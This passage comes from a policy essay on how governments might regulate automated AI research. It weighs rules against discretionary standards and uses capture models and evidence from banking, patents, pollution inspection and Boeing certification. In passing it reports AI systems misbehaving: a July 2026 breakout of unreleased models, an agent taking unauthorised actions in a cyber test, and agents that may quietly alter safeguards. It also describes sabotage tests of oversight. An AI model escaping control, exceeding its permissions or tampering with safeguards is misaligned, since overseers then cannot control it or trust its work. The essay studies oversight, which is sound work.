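| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

The fixed minimum does best in every row, and keeps its advantage until *b* reaches 0.5. The regulator can set it knowing only how far the company's interests differ from the public's, which may be easier to judge from outside than the details of a particular project.

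Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the party that delegates a decision worse off, unless the two sides' interests conflict extremely. This is awkward for proposals like Anthropic's, in which companies make the decisions and the government can block some of them. But Dessein was writing about authority within organisations. The conflict could also easily be extreme when a company might gain a lead over its rivals and the government fears a catastrophe.

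### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the regulator knows the odds, but with a new technology it may have no idea how often projects will turn out to be dangerous. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a decision-maker in this position, who picks the arrangement with the least bad worst case. If the regulator guesses 0.5, it could be wrong by 0.5, for a loss of 0.25. If it defers, the loss is never more than *b*². Among arrangements without randomness, full deference is therefore best until *b* reaches 0.5, well above the earlier limit of 0.29, so the case for letting the company decide is stronger when the regulator knows less.

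He and colleagues show that randomising does better. In their example, *b* is 0.5. Applied to restrictions, this means the regulator imposes a level of 0.75 with a probability of one in three, and otherwise lets the company choose any level up to 0.5. The worst expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. But a regulator that set safety limits by lottery would find it hard to show that its decisions weren't arbitrary, and Amodei wants the law to prevent arbitrary decisions.

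One feature of their best arrangement would work without a lottery. The company can either accept a strict default or move to a much looser range of limits, with nothing in between. A company would nearly always want slightly looser limits, so choosing them would reveal little about its project. A large jump would give the company looser limits than it wants unless its project needs few restrictions.

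Squared error also treats too much strictness and too much leniency as equally bad, which is hard to accept if leniency could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose being too lenient is four times as bad as being too strict by the same amount. The regulator's best guess then rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, and deferring is better only while *b* is below about 0.19. Anyone who thinks the worst outcomes are irreversible would set the limit even lower.

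The example also assumes that the company already has its knowledge, whereas real companies have to decide how much testing to pay for. In *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov (2011) let the expert choose how many tests to run and got nearly the opposite of Dessein's result. Asking the expert for advice often worked better than delegating the decision, which was best only for a fairly narrow range of moderate bias. A decision-maker who keeps control can threaten to ignore the expert unless the expert investigates thoroughly. These are computer calculations from a preliminary draft, so they show that the result can occur, not that it holds in general.

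In McCarty's later model, the company has a reason to investigate less, while in this one it has a reason to investigate more. Which applies to AI probably depends on whether a project can go ahead without evidence that it is safe. A company that must show safety before starting has to run the tests, but one that can proceed until officials find a problem may prefer not to look. The chance to influence officials can also be an incentive to investigate. In the formal model of capture in Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, an industry produces more information when doing so may also win the regulator over.

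### How wide the gap is for automated AI research

In the United States, closing the gap would mainly be the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier AI, which was renamed CAISSI in 2026. IFP has recommended that Congress give it at least 184 staff and $84 million a year. A company that only just met the research-spending test in Anthropic's proposed framework would spend about twelve times that budget on AI research alone. Anthropic alone has roughly 30,000 AI agents at work, compared with the 184 staff recommended for the centre.

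Regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more, according to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila. IFP's recommended budget comes to about $457,000 per staff member, but that has to cover computing, offices and outside contracts as well as salaries.

Money would not give officials access to what the companies keep private. IFP lists what outsiders would need to know to follow automated research, including how often people review each type of task, how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Companies disclose most of this voluntarily or not at all. For example, much recent progress has come from a training method that rewards models for answers a computer can check, but outsiders still poorly understand how its scale affects what models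 can do.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to publish safety frameworks that cover models they use internally. IFP points out that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 breakout of its unreleased models, so a regulator that relied on these laws could have missed one of the clearest warnings so far.

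*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the full version of IFP's report, mentions a US government programme that provides 30 days of early access to new models. This gives defenders time to find and fix software flaws before attackers can use the same models. By the time early access begins, though, the company may have been using the model for its own research for months.

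Even with full access, officials would need to agree on what to measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes and criticises a set of measures that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2026. Some track automation itself, using AI systems' scores on research tasks, gains in computing efficiency and the views of staff. Others track oversight. In one, a company would tell an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether the company's normal safeguards caught the sabotage. In another, the company would work out how long past serious defects went unnoticed and who or what had reviewed the work.

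Bodkin and colleagues object that most of these figures lag behind events, and that nobody has said what value would be too high. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their own measures. OpenAI's include how quickly researchers run experiments and how often they have to step in on tasks of different lengths. Neither company has proposed a level at which it would have to slow down.

The measurements can also conflict. IFP reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's benchmarks showed its recent models improving faster than the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no speed-up. An official deciding that month whether automation was accelerating AI could have defended either answer.

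### What company staff still know

The assumption that AI companies know the right answer and regulators do not is getting weaker, because people inside the companies read less and less of what their AI systems produce.

Bodkin and colleagues collected several accounts of AI company staff losing touch with work done by models. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and added that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work led by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read the work of another. People had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

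Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described the steps by which organisations adopt AI, and places Anthropic at step 3, moving towards step 4. At step 3, people manage the work only by exception. At step 4, AI starts most of the agents, while people state what they want and watch for problems. Neither step includes a check that anyone understands the result. Anthropic's measure of the work that Claude "leads" also requires a person only to supervise and approve the output, not to understand it.

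These remarks come from a few people, and the researchers quoting them are arguing for audits that test whether staff understand their own work. But Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that they were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. The rate of comments was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. This is a rough measure, since a careful reviewer may have no comments to make, and company teams may work differently.

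Some experimental evidence suggests that relying on AI reduces understanding. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. The result applies most directly to people learning something new, which is a large part of AI research.

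The head of a large research team doesn't read every line of code but can often tell from the results whether an experiment worked. The risks of automated research are harder to see this way, because the headline results may look fine even if an agent has quietly cut a corner or changed a safeguard. Bodkin and colleagues warn that such flaws may be impossible to detect once they are in a trained model.

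Suppose that the company in the worked example no longer knows the right level of restriction but has an estimate, with a typical error 80% as large as the regulator's. The loss from deferring is now *b*² plus the company's squared error, so deferring is better than guessing only while *b* is below about 0.17, compared with 0.29 before. The regulator has less reason to defer because the company knows less, even though the regulator has learned nothing new.

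When AI research is automated, a researcher interviewed by an official may explain a change to the training code by repeating what one AI system reported about another's work. The official is then relying on the AI systems. Asking for the logs and running independent tests might be more useful. On some questions, an inspector who can do both without restriction might soon know as much as the company's employees.

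### What governments know, and how they could learn more

Governments have long experience with much of what would make an advanced model dangerous, such as weapons and cyber operations. IFP wants CAISI to work with the Departments of War and Energy and the intelligence agencies, and wants the National Security Agency to supply data on how well AI performs in the agency's code-breaking work. A company can measure how quickly its model finds software flaws, but an intelligence agency is probably better placed to judge how much that would help a hostile state. This expertise is less useful for automated research itself, because no government runs a comparable research programme to use as a reference.

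Government testers can also discover AI misbehaviour themselves, without waiting for a company to report it. Fist and colleagues cite incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, as evidence that developers are struggling to monitor and control new systems. In the institute's incident, an AI agent took unauthorised actions during a cyber test.

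Experience in other fields suggests that agencies can build lasting expertise. Moss and Carpenter describe Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's comparison of US agencies with different degrees of independence from industry. The Food and Drug Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture had all developed their own scientific competence, and were much more independent than the agency that oversees gun dealers. A comparison of so few agencies can't prove that the expertise caused the independence, because strong political backing might help an agency gain both.

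Hiring from industry is the quickest way to acquire expertise, but it risks regulatory capture. Von Knebel reports that some studies find companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, so an official who hopes for an industry job may have reason to be competent and strict. But there is also evidence that commissioners who later join the industry become more favourable to it in their last year in office. A ban on such moves would remove that temptation but make government jobs less attractive to the specialists regulators need.

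IFP suggests placing CAISI staff inside the leading companies. The staff would see internal projects and working habits that they could not learn about from reports. They would also work every day alongside the people they were supposed to judge, which is how Kwak thinks cultural capture happens. Rotating staff would reduce that danger, but von Knebel warns that knowledge from temporary arrangements can leave with the people who gained it, and the agency may end up more dependent than before.

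An agency can get knowledge from outside experts without changing its staff, but the advice can depend on who is chosen. Von Knebel gives the example of the European Union's expert group on AI ethics, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. The group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favor of the "positive vision" that industry representatives preferred.

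Using AI may be a small agency's best option. Tran and colleagues used a language model to go through public comments, and Anthropic used Claude to analyse its own staff's work. A regulator could use similar methods to search a company's logs for unreviewed training runs, a search that would otherwise take more inspectors than it could hire. But the most capable models belong to the companies under inspection. An agency that used one company's model to inspect another would avoid the most direct conflict of interest, though the two companies might share an interest in lenient findings.

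### Whether fixed rules avoid the problem

A regulator's ignorance makes fixed rules worse too, although the expertise gap is often treated as a reason to prefer them to case-by-case judgement. In the worked example, the guess of 0.5 is in effect a fixed rule that applies the same restriction to every project. Its average loss of 0.083 comes entirely from not knowing which projects are dangerous. That loss is the same whatever the company's motives, whereas the loss from deferring to the company depends on how far its interests differ from the public's. Ignorance by itself therefore favours letting the company decide, and the fixed rule is better only when the conflict of interest is serious.

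Lawmakers who want a less crude rule have to set a threshold, and they may know no more than the officials who would apply a standard. Bodkin and colleagues cite Field, Douglas and Krueger's survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated research as a serious or primary risk. The researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway acceleration it is meant to prevent. If the companies supply the numbers for the threshold, they influence the rule itself.

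Still, the gap affects rules and standards at different times. Lawmakers need the knowledge once, when they write the rule, and they can take evidence in public from rival companies, academics and former employees. At that point, companies also don't know exactly which future projects they will have to defend. An official who applies a standard needs new knowledge for every case, and most of it will come from the company that wants a particular answer.

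A fixed rule also becomes outdated as the technology changes. METR's data, which IFP cites, suggest that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. If the right level of restriction shifts by 0.2 on average after lawmakers have set the rule at 0.5, the rule's average loss rises from 0.083 to 0.123. Deferring to the company is then better than the rule until *b* reaches about 0.35.

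Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed in 2024 that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. Lawmakers could adopt this as a minimum without estimating the risk of any project, like the fixed minimum in the worked example. But Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing if the person giving it doesn't understand the work. An inspector might find a signature for every training run and still not know whether anyone at the company could explain what the run had changed.

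## Whether discretion makes capture easier

The expertise gap weakens lawmakers who write rules as well as officials who apply standards, so it doesn't settle which of the two companies can capture more easily. The case against standards needs a further argument, about discretion. It has four premises:

1. Outsiders can't easily tell a lenient decision under a standard from a carefully considered one.
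2. Officials make many such decisions, and few people watch them.
3. The company takes part in every decision, while the public rarely takes part in any.
4. Each lenient decision becomes a precedent for later ones.

If all four are true, a company can gain through a long series of small decisions what it could not have gained in an open dispute over a rule.

Suppose a law forbids automated research that poses an unacceptable risk, and a company wants its agents to run training experiments for a month without a person approving each one. An official decides that the risk is acceptable and gives three pages of reasons. An impartial official might have written the same three pages, so even if this one was hoping for a job at the company, investigators may find no evidence of it. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe needs an explicit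 agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. An official who hopes for a job needs no agreement, because the industry's past hiring already shows what it rewards.

The agency will also have to decide whether the company's monitoring is good enough, whether a change to the project needs a new approval, and what to do when an agent breaks a condition. Journalists may cover the first of these decisions but probably not the many that follow. Outsiders may not even know that a decision is pending. The company's lawyers and engineers will work on every decision, since any one could delay a valuable project. When a rival asks for the same permission, it can cite the first company's approval. A duty to treat equally capable models alike, one of the safeguards in Anthropic's framework, would give the rival's argument legal force.

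The argument also assumes that officials will use their discretion mostly in the companies' favour. They could instead use it to stop dangerous projects that no rule covers, which is the main reason for giving it to them.

### Who writes the tests

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal AI law, calls for "adaptive institutions" that can update their standards as evidence comes in. In a commentary with the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Khan (2026) replies that "adaptive" implies "discretionary". She writes that a body that updates its own standards is "continuously open to influence by the ...".

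Khan worries most about the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. It uses this term for any AI development that AI speeds up, which is broader than Anthropic's usage. There is no agreed way to measure this. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with the leading AI companies, academics, security agencies and foreign partners, and the companies would then supply the measurements. Khan objects that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. Even if Congress passed a neutral law, the companies would still shape what it required in practice.

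Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show how much the definition matters. The same research scores zero if the benchmark counts only fully autonomous work, 26% if it counts work that Claude "led", and more than 90% if it counts any work in which Claude took part. An official applying a 20% limit would find either no problem or a serious one, depending on which definition was chosen long before the case arrived. Even an honest official's decision would favour whoever chose the definition.

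Khan wants to keep the companies involved because most of the relevant expertise is inside them. But she wants the agency to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say over their content. She thinks that without that structure, the government would lend its authority to what the industry prefers, and that a more modest agency without that authority would be better.

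Her point about benchmarks also counts against rules, because a fixed limit on AI-led research would need the same measurement. Companies would have to influence that measurement before Congress adopted the limit, whereas an adaptive agency gives them another chance at every revision. But revision also lets the agency replace a bad benchmark, which Congress might leave in place for a decade.

### Why a legislature might limit its own agency

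Laffont and Tirole make the formal case for limiting discretion in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published in a journal in 1991). Their model has a legislature, an agency and a monopoly company. The company knows whether its costs are low or high, but the legislature doesn't, so a low-cost company can pass as a high-cost one and keep the difference. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the true costs. It can show the legislature this proof or claim that it found nothing, but it can't invent proof.

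The company will therefore reward silence, usually with favours such as offering a future job or withholding public criticism. Favours are an inefficient way to reward someone, which limits what a company can offer.

For example, suppose that hiding the proof is worth $10 million to the company, and that the company has to spend $2 to give officials something they value at $1. It can then offer them something they value at $5 million at most. The legislature can prevent the deal by rewarding officials with at least $5 million for producing the proof. It can also change the regulation so that hiding the proof is worth less. If hiding it were worth only $4 million to the company, a reward of $2 million would be enough.

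Laffont and Tirole measure an agency's discretion by how much the final decision depends on its report. They found that the legislature should respond to the threat of collusion by making the company's profit depend less on that report, so that the company gains less by influencing it. In their model, this means giving the company a weaker incentive to cut costs, so the protection against capture makes the industry less efficient.

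In automated research, an agency can do the equivalent of hiding proof by reporting that the evidence of danger is inconclusive. That report could be worth billions to a company if it lets a project go ahead without limits, but it would be worth less if the law imposed some minimum restriction whatever the agency reported. OpenAI's plan lowers the stakes in a different way, by having CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but not approve or block anything. A company has less reason to influence a finding that can't stop it, though such a finding also protects the public less.

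In the model, an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance than when it benefits from disclosure, so a company that wants a finding hidden may have more influence than you would expect from its spending alone. Pressure from opposing groups also doesn't necessarily cancel out in the model, because the distortions can add up. Encouraging safety groups to lobby as hard as the companies would therefore not necessarily bring an official back to the right decision.

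Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature serves the public. They call this "clearly an oversimplification", since interest groups also influence legislators. The assumption seriously limits the model's usefulness for choosing between rules and standards. A model with an honest legislature and a corruptible agency is bound to make limits on the agency look attractive, because it leaves out the possibility that companies influence those limits.

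In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, a companion paper with almost the same title, Laffont and Tirole (1989) ask why lawmakers would restrict regulators at all. If regulators always served the public, any restriction would be a "self-mutilation", so a rational explanation has to start from mistrust. Their example is that US utility regulators are commonly banned from paying public money to the companies they oversee. An honest regulator could use such payments to set more efficient prices, but one that sides with the company could use them to enrich it.

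Which arrangement is better depends on how much collusion harms the public under each, and on how well consumers and the media can investigate the regulator. The companion paper therefore shows that the threat of collusion can justify limiting discretion, but not that a limited agency always does better. The case for limits is strongest where a restriction makes wrongdoing easier for outsiders to prove.

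### How companies capture rules

Companies can influence a rule while lawmakers draft it, obtain an exemption from it, or benefit as it goes out of date. Each possibility weakens the argument against case-by-case standards.

A rule makes leniency easy to see only if the rule itself is sound. If the industry persuades Congress to cap computing power just above what companies plan to use, every planned project is lawful and no official has to make a lenient decision. A critic trying to show that companies had captured the rule would have to work out what cap an impartial legislature would have chosen, which is about as hard as working out what an impartial official would have decided.

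One of OpenAI's proposals shows how a fixed rule can favour the companies that draft it. CAISI would have a statutory deadline for each evaluation, and if it missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This rule leaves little to anyone's judgement, but as Khan points out, it would restrain companies least when the agency was most overloaded. She suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead. A company could benefit from OpenAI's version without influencing any official, although it would gain if Congress kept CAISI's budget small.

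Companies also take part in drafting rules, and have more reason to than in any single case, because a rule that will govern 50 projects is worth roughly 50 times as much to them as one approval. The main provisions usually get public attention, but a definition or a late exemption may not. Cédric O's lobbying for Mistral, for instance, concerned an exemption from the EU's AI Act. Khan adds that passing a law doesn't settle its definitions. Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the United States still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. The delay shows how much of a rule can remain undecided after public debate has ended, though it isn't evidence of capture.

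A rule set by statute is also harder to change than a precedent. An agency can usually depart from an earlier decision if it explains why, but Congress has to pass a new law to change a statute. A law can therefore fall behind technology. According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, India's pollution limits refer to the in-person inspections that regulators have long used. Sensors can now report a factory's emissions continuously, but it is unclear whether a regulator could punish a factory based on their readings. Polluters may have had no part in this, but it would become capture if they worked to keep the law unchanged.

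### Fifty decisions under a rule and a standard

A simple calculation shows what the argument against standards has to prove. Suppose 50 automated research projects come up over several years, and the government should restrict all of them. Under a rule, companies have one chance to influence the law, and all 50 projects escape restriction if they succeed, while none do if they fail. Under a standard, companies have a separate chance to influence the decision on each project.

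If companies have a 0.1 probability of capturing the rule, the average number of lenient outcomes is 0.1 × 50, or 5. If they have a 0.3 probability of capturing each decision under the standard, the average is 15, so the rule does better. If the probabilities are instead 0.3 for the rule and 0.05 for each decision, the averages are 15 and 2.5, so the standard does better. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

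The number of decisions doesn't affect which approach has the lower average. With 500 projects instead of 50, all the averages would be ten times as large and their order would be the same. So a standard isn't worse just because officials make many decisions under it. The number of decisions matters only if it makes each one easier to influence than the drafting of a rule, for example because nobody is watching.

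Precedent matters much more. In the case that favours the standard, each decision has a 0.05 probability of being lenient. If every decision after the first lenient one is also lenient, the average number of lenient decisions rises from 2.5 to about 32, twice as many as under the rule. This happens only if lenient decisions bind later officials and strict ones don't. If the first decision settled all the others either way, the average would still be 2.5. There is some reason to expect only lenient decisions to bind, because a company can usually appeal against a strict decision, while members of the public may have no way to challenge a lenient one.

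A rule can also do worse than discretion if it goes out of date. In the case that favours the rule, suppose that companies fail to capture it but new methods put the last 25 projects outside its terms. The average under the rule then rises from 5 to 27.5.

| Assumptions | Average lenient outcomes under the rule | Average under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of capture is 0.1 for the rule and 0.3 for each decision | 5 | 15 |
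| Probability of capture is 0.3 for the rule and 0.05 for each decision | 15 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 and 0.05, and every decision after a lenient one is also lenient | 15 | 32 |
| 0.1 and 0.3, and an uncaptured rule misses the last 25 projects | 27.5 | 15 |

The averages also don't show how much the outcomes vary. If companies have a 0.1 chance of capturing the rule and a 0.3 chance of capturing each decision under the standard, the rule produces no lenient outcomes nine times out of ten and 50 the tenth time, while the standard nearly always produces between 8 and 22. If a single lenient decision were enough to cause a catastrophe, the standard would be far worse, because it would almost certainly produce at least one. Even at 0.05 per decision, the chance of at least one in 50 is 92%, compared with 30% under a rule that companies have a 0.3 chance of capturing.

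But few lenient decisions would be that dangerous. If each had a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, then with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05, the overall risk would be about 12% under the rule and 2.5% under the standard. Someone who thinks almost any unrestricted project could be disastrous therefore has a much stronger reason to want a rule than someone who thinks only a few could be.

### Whether outsiders can recognise leniency

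American bank supervision provides an unusually good test of the claim that leniency is hard to see. Normally, if one regulator gives better ratings than another, it may simply oversee better banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by studying banks that state and federal examiners took turns to inspect. Under a 1994 law the examiners alternate every 12 or 18 months, so neither side can choose to arrive when a bank is doing badly. The study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

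At the end of each examination, examiners rate the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, even though both applied the same rules to the same banks. State examiners also upgraded banks more often, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap appeared in every part of the rating but was largest for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

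This supports the premise that discretion can conceal leniency. A single generous rating would have looked like ordinary professional judgement, and the pattern was visible only because a second examiner rated the same bank. The leniency was probably harmful. States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and banks with a larger gap between their state and federal ratings were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

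The study is much weaker evidence that industry causes the leniency. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient mainly because they cared about the local economy. Local unemployment explained more of the difference between states than any other factor they tried, and shortages of money and skilled staff explained some of the rest. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including examiners' hope of jobs in banking. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2012 draft by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, listed "regulatory capture by industry constituents" among the explanations, but the 2013 abstract omits it.

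Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, an examiner who is lenient with a bank to protect local jobs isn't captured unless the bank deliberately brought about that leniency. An AI official might similarly be lenient out of concern for national competitiveness. The public could still have too little protection, but restricting officials' later jobs would do little to help.

When state and federal examiners alternated, a generous state rating didn't stop the next federal examiner from lowering it, so leniency did not simply accumulate. But alternation also weakened strict decisions, and state examiners were most lenient compared with federal ones when the local economy was doing badly, which is when banks most need close supervision. Whether lenient decisions build on one another seems to depend on who makes the next decision as well as on how general the legal test is.

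### Whether unwatched decisions favour industry

The strongest evidence for the discretion argument comes from the US patent office. Examiners decide whether to grant a patent and how much it should cover. A supervisor has to review each decision, but *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) describes this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp", because supervisors are busy and the office rewards them for their unit's output. Many examiners later take better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications.

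Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, an increase of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The result held when the researchers compared the same examiner's decisions across firms and accounted for some firms being more successful in general.

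Several other findings make an innocent explanation less likely. The office assigns applications within each specialist unit roughly at random, so these examiners weren't just picking easy cases from firms they liked. They were also more generous to other firms in their future employer's postal district, perhaps because they saw those firms as possible employers too. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring, and it extended to firms near the examiner's old university, where examiners tend to look for work. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests the inventions were less valuable.

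The patent evidence supports well the premise that officials make many decisions with little oversight. It also supports the claim that leniency is hard to recognise, since no single patent would have revealed the pattern. But the researchers could find the pattern only because they had so many decisions to compare. A regulator that approves five automated research projects a year would make too few decisions for useful statistical analysis, although journalists and legislators could examine each decision more closely.

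The favouritism also affected only a small share of the office's work. Examiners who later joined law firms handled 7% of applications. They were somewhat more generous to everyone, but even if every application they handled had received the full increase of about 16 percentage points that their future employers received, roughly 1% of the office's decisions would have changed. Favouritism could affect a much larger share of an AI agency's work. A patent examiner deals with many law firms and will join at most one or two of them, whereas an official overseeing the few companies that train advanced models might see a possible employer in every case.

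Even this may not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because examiners who want a job might be lenient without any law firm trying to influence them. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that they found no sign of explicit agreements, and that unspoken understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern. They also warn against concluding that the patent office should ban examiners from taking such jobs, partly because the prospect of a good job may make examiners work harder.

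Research on other agencies has found different results. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier research tended not to find capture among bank examiners, and that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, hired its harsher prosecutors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that researchers' views of such hiring vary by agency. One possible reason is that a law firm can sell a prosecutor's toughness in court to clients, while a strict patent examiner offers nothing similar.

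Officials can also make good decisions when no one is watching. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator had too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the rules required, so it chose which ones to visit. If the discretion argument is right, companies should be able to influence this kind of decision, because it is frequent and obscure, and a factory that avoids a visit can pollute with little risk of punishment.

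Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested what would happen if officials could not choose which plants got extra inspections. They worked with the regulator on 960 heavily polluting plants. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, the researchers randomly picked 481 plants for extra inspections and left the other 479 as a comparison group. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. Because the extra inspections were assigned at random, officials could not use them to protect a favoured plant or pursue a suspicious one.

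The extra visits roughly doubled the rate of inspection, but compliance rose only slightly. Some plants just above the legal limit moved just below it. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose, because officials already knew roughly which plants those were. They visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones they thought dirtiest up to ten times a year. They also punished only the worst offenders, sometimes by closing a plant, so an average plant had little reason to fear even frequent visits.

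Duflo and colleagues then modeled how the regulator and the plants behave to estimate the effect of officials' discretion. They calculated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure comes from simulations, so it depends on the model being right. In the experiment itself, taking away officials' choice made the extra visits less effective at finding extreme polluters.

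The result counts against the assumption that officials mostly use unwatched decisions to help industry. It doesn't rule out favouritism towards particular plants. The regulator also had poor information, since it judged a whole year's pollution from a few visits of about half an hour. A separate experiment by some of the same researchers, on the private auditors whom Gujarat's factories hired, produced much less favourable results.

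The Gujarat officials had discretion over where to look, but the law set fixed numerical limits on pollution. This suggests that, for automated research, the law could fix some limits on what companies may do and let inspectors choose which logs, projects and training runs to examine. A company could still benefit by persuading inspectors to look elsewhere. But an inspector who found an unapproved training run would not have to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

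None of these studies compares a rule with a standard for the same activity. They also provide little evidence on whether the public's absence changes decisions, because none of them varied who took part. They cover only officials applying the law, so they can't show how often companies capture the legislators who write it. The choice between 0.1 and 0.3 in the 50-decision example depends on that comparison.

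### When the charge of capture serves the industry

The argument that discretion makes capture easier is easy to misuse. An opponent of regulation can warn that companies will capture any agency that exercises judgement, then reject fixed rules as too crude for a fast-moving technology. Each objection may be reasonable on its own, but together they leave companies free to do what they like, as corrosive capture would.

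One way to judge a warning about capture is to ask what the person giving it would accept instead. Someone who really fears that companies will influence officials should be open to a fixed limit, or to a standard with narrower grounds for approval. Someone who opposes those too probably has a different objection, such as the cost of regulation, and can argue for it directly. What people said about regulation before they had money at stake is also useful evidence.

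The patent study is good evidence that officials sometimes favour possible employers, even if those citing it are self-interested. But on Moss and Carpenter's arithmetic, anyone arguing against having any limit has to show that capture would wipe out the whole benefit of regulation, not just that some capture will happen. The patent office's favouritism was probably harmful, but it would be hard to argue from a change in about 1% of decisions that examiners should stop reviewing patents.

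## How Boeing's own staff helped certify the 737 MAX

Many of the people who decide whether a new aircraft meets the safety rules work for its manufacturer, whereas bank and patent examiners work for the government. Under this arrangement, called delegated certification, the manufacturer's employees make findings of compliance on the regulator's behalf. The FAA, on which Amodei models his proposal for AI, relies on it heavily.

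The Boeing 737 MAX is an unusually well-documented failure of delegated certification. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, and two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Investigators obtained enough internal records to trace a single dangerous feature from design to approval and see who knew about it at each stage.

### How delegated certification works

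A manufacturer can't sell an aircraft in the United States until the FAA has certified it. The agency has limited staff, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best, so the law lets it delegate some of the checking to them. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do it too, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation in which they received about 600,000 pages of records.

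Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Some were consultants and others worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA adopted a rule creating the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it instead authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees to do the certifying.

Boeing had so much experience with delegated work that it could appoint the members of its certification unit with minimal FAA involvement. The unit had about 1,500 members, whom Boeing paid and supervised even though their job was to represent the FAA.

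The certifiers also had less contact with the FAA than their predecessors. Boeing managers and advisers passed information between the two, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency's specialists. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't make decisions as the FAA would. The engineer thought this check no longer existed.

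The approval of part of an aircraft goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer writes a certification plan, which explains how it will show that the part meets the rules.
2. The FAA decides which documents it will approve itself and which it will leave to the company's certifiers.
3. The manufacturer's engineers carry out tests and write safety analyses.
4. A certifier, or an FAA engineer if the agency has kept the document, decides whether the evidence shows compliance.
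5. The FAA reviews the certifiers' work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and certifies the aircraft if it meets the minimum standards.

The FAA meant to delegate the certification of well-understood, low-risk designs and to handle anything novel or critical to safety itself. But it can delegate more work as a project goes on, and it did so with the 737 MAX. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

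The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 24 engineers, only six of them senior. That was roughly one engineer for every 60 Boeing certifiers, and the engineers also had certification work of their own. The agency could dismiss a certifier who did the job badly, but it seldom did. In one case under the older system, it took more than three years to remove someone whose work had worried it.

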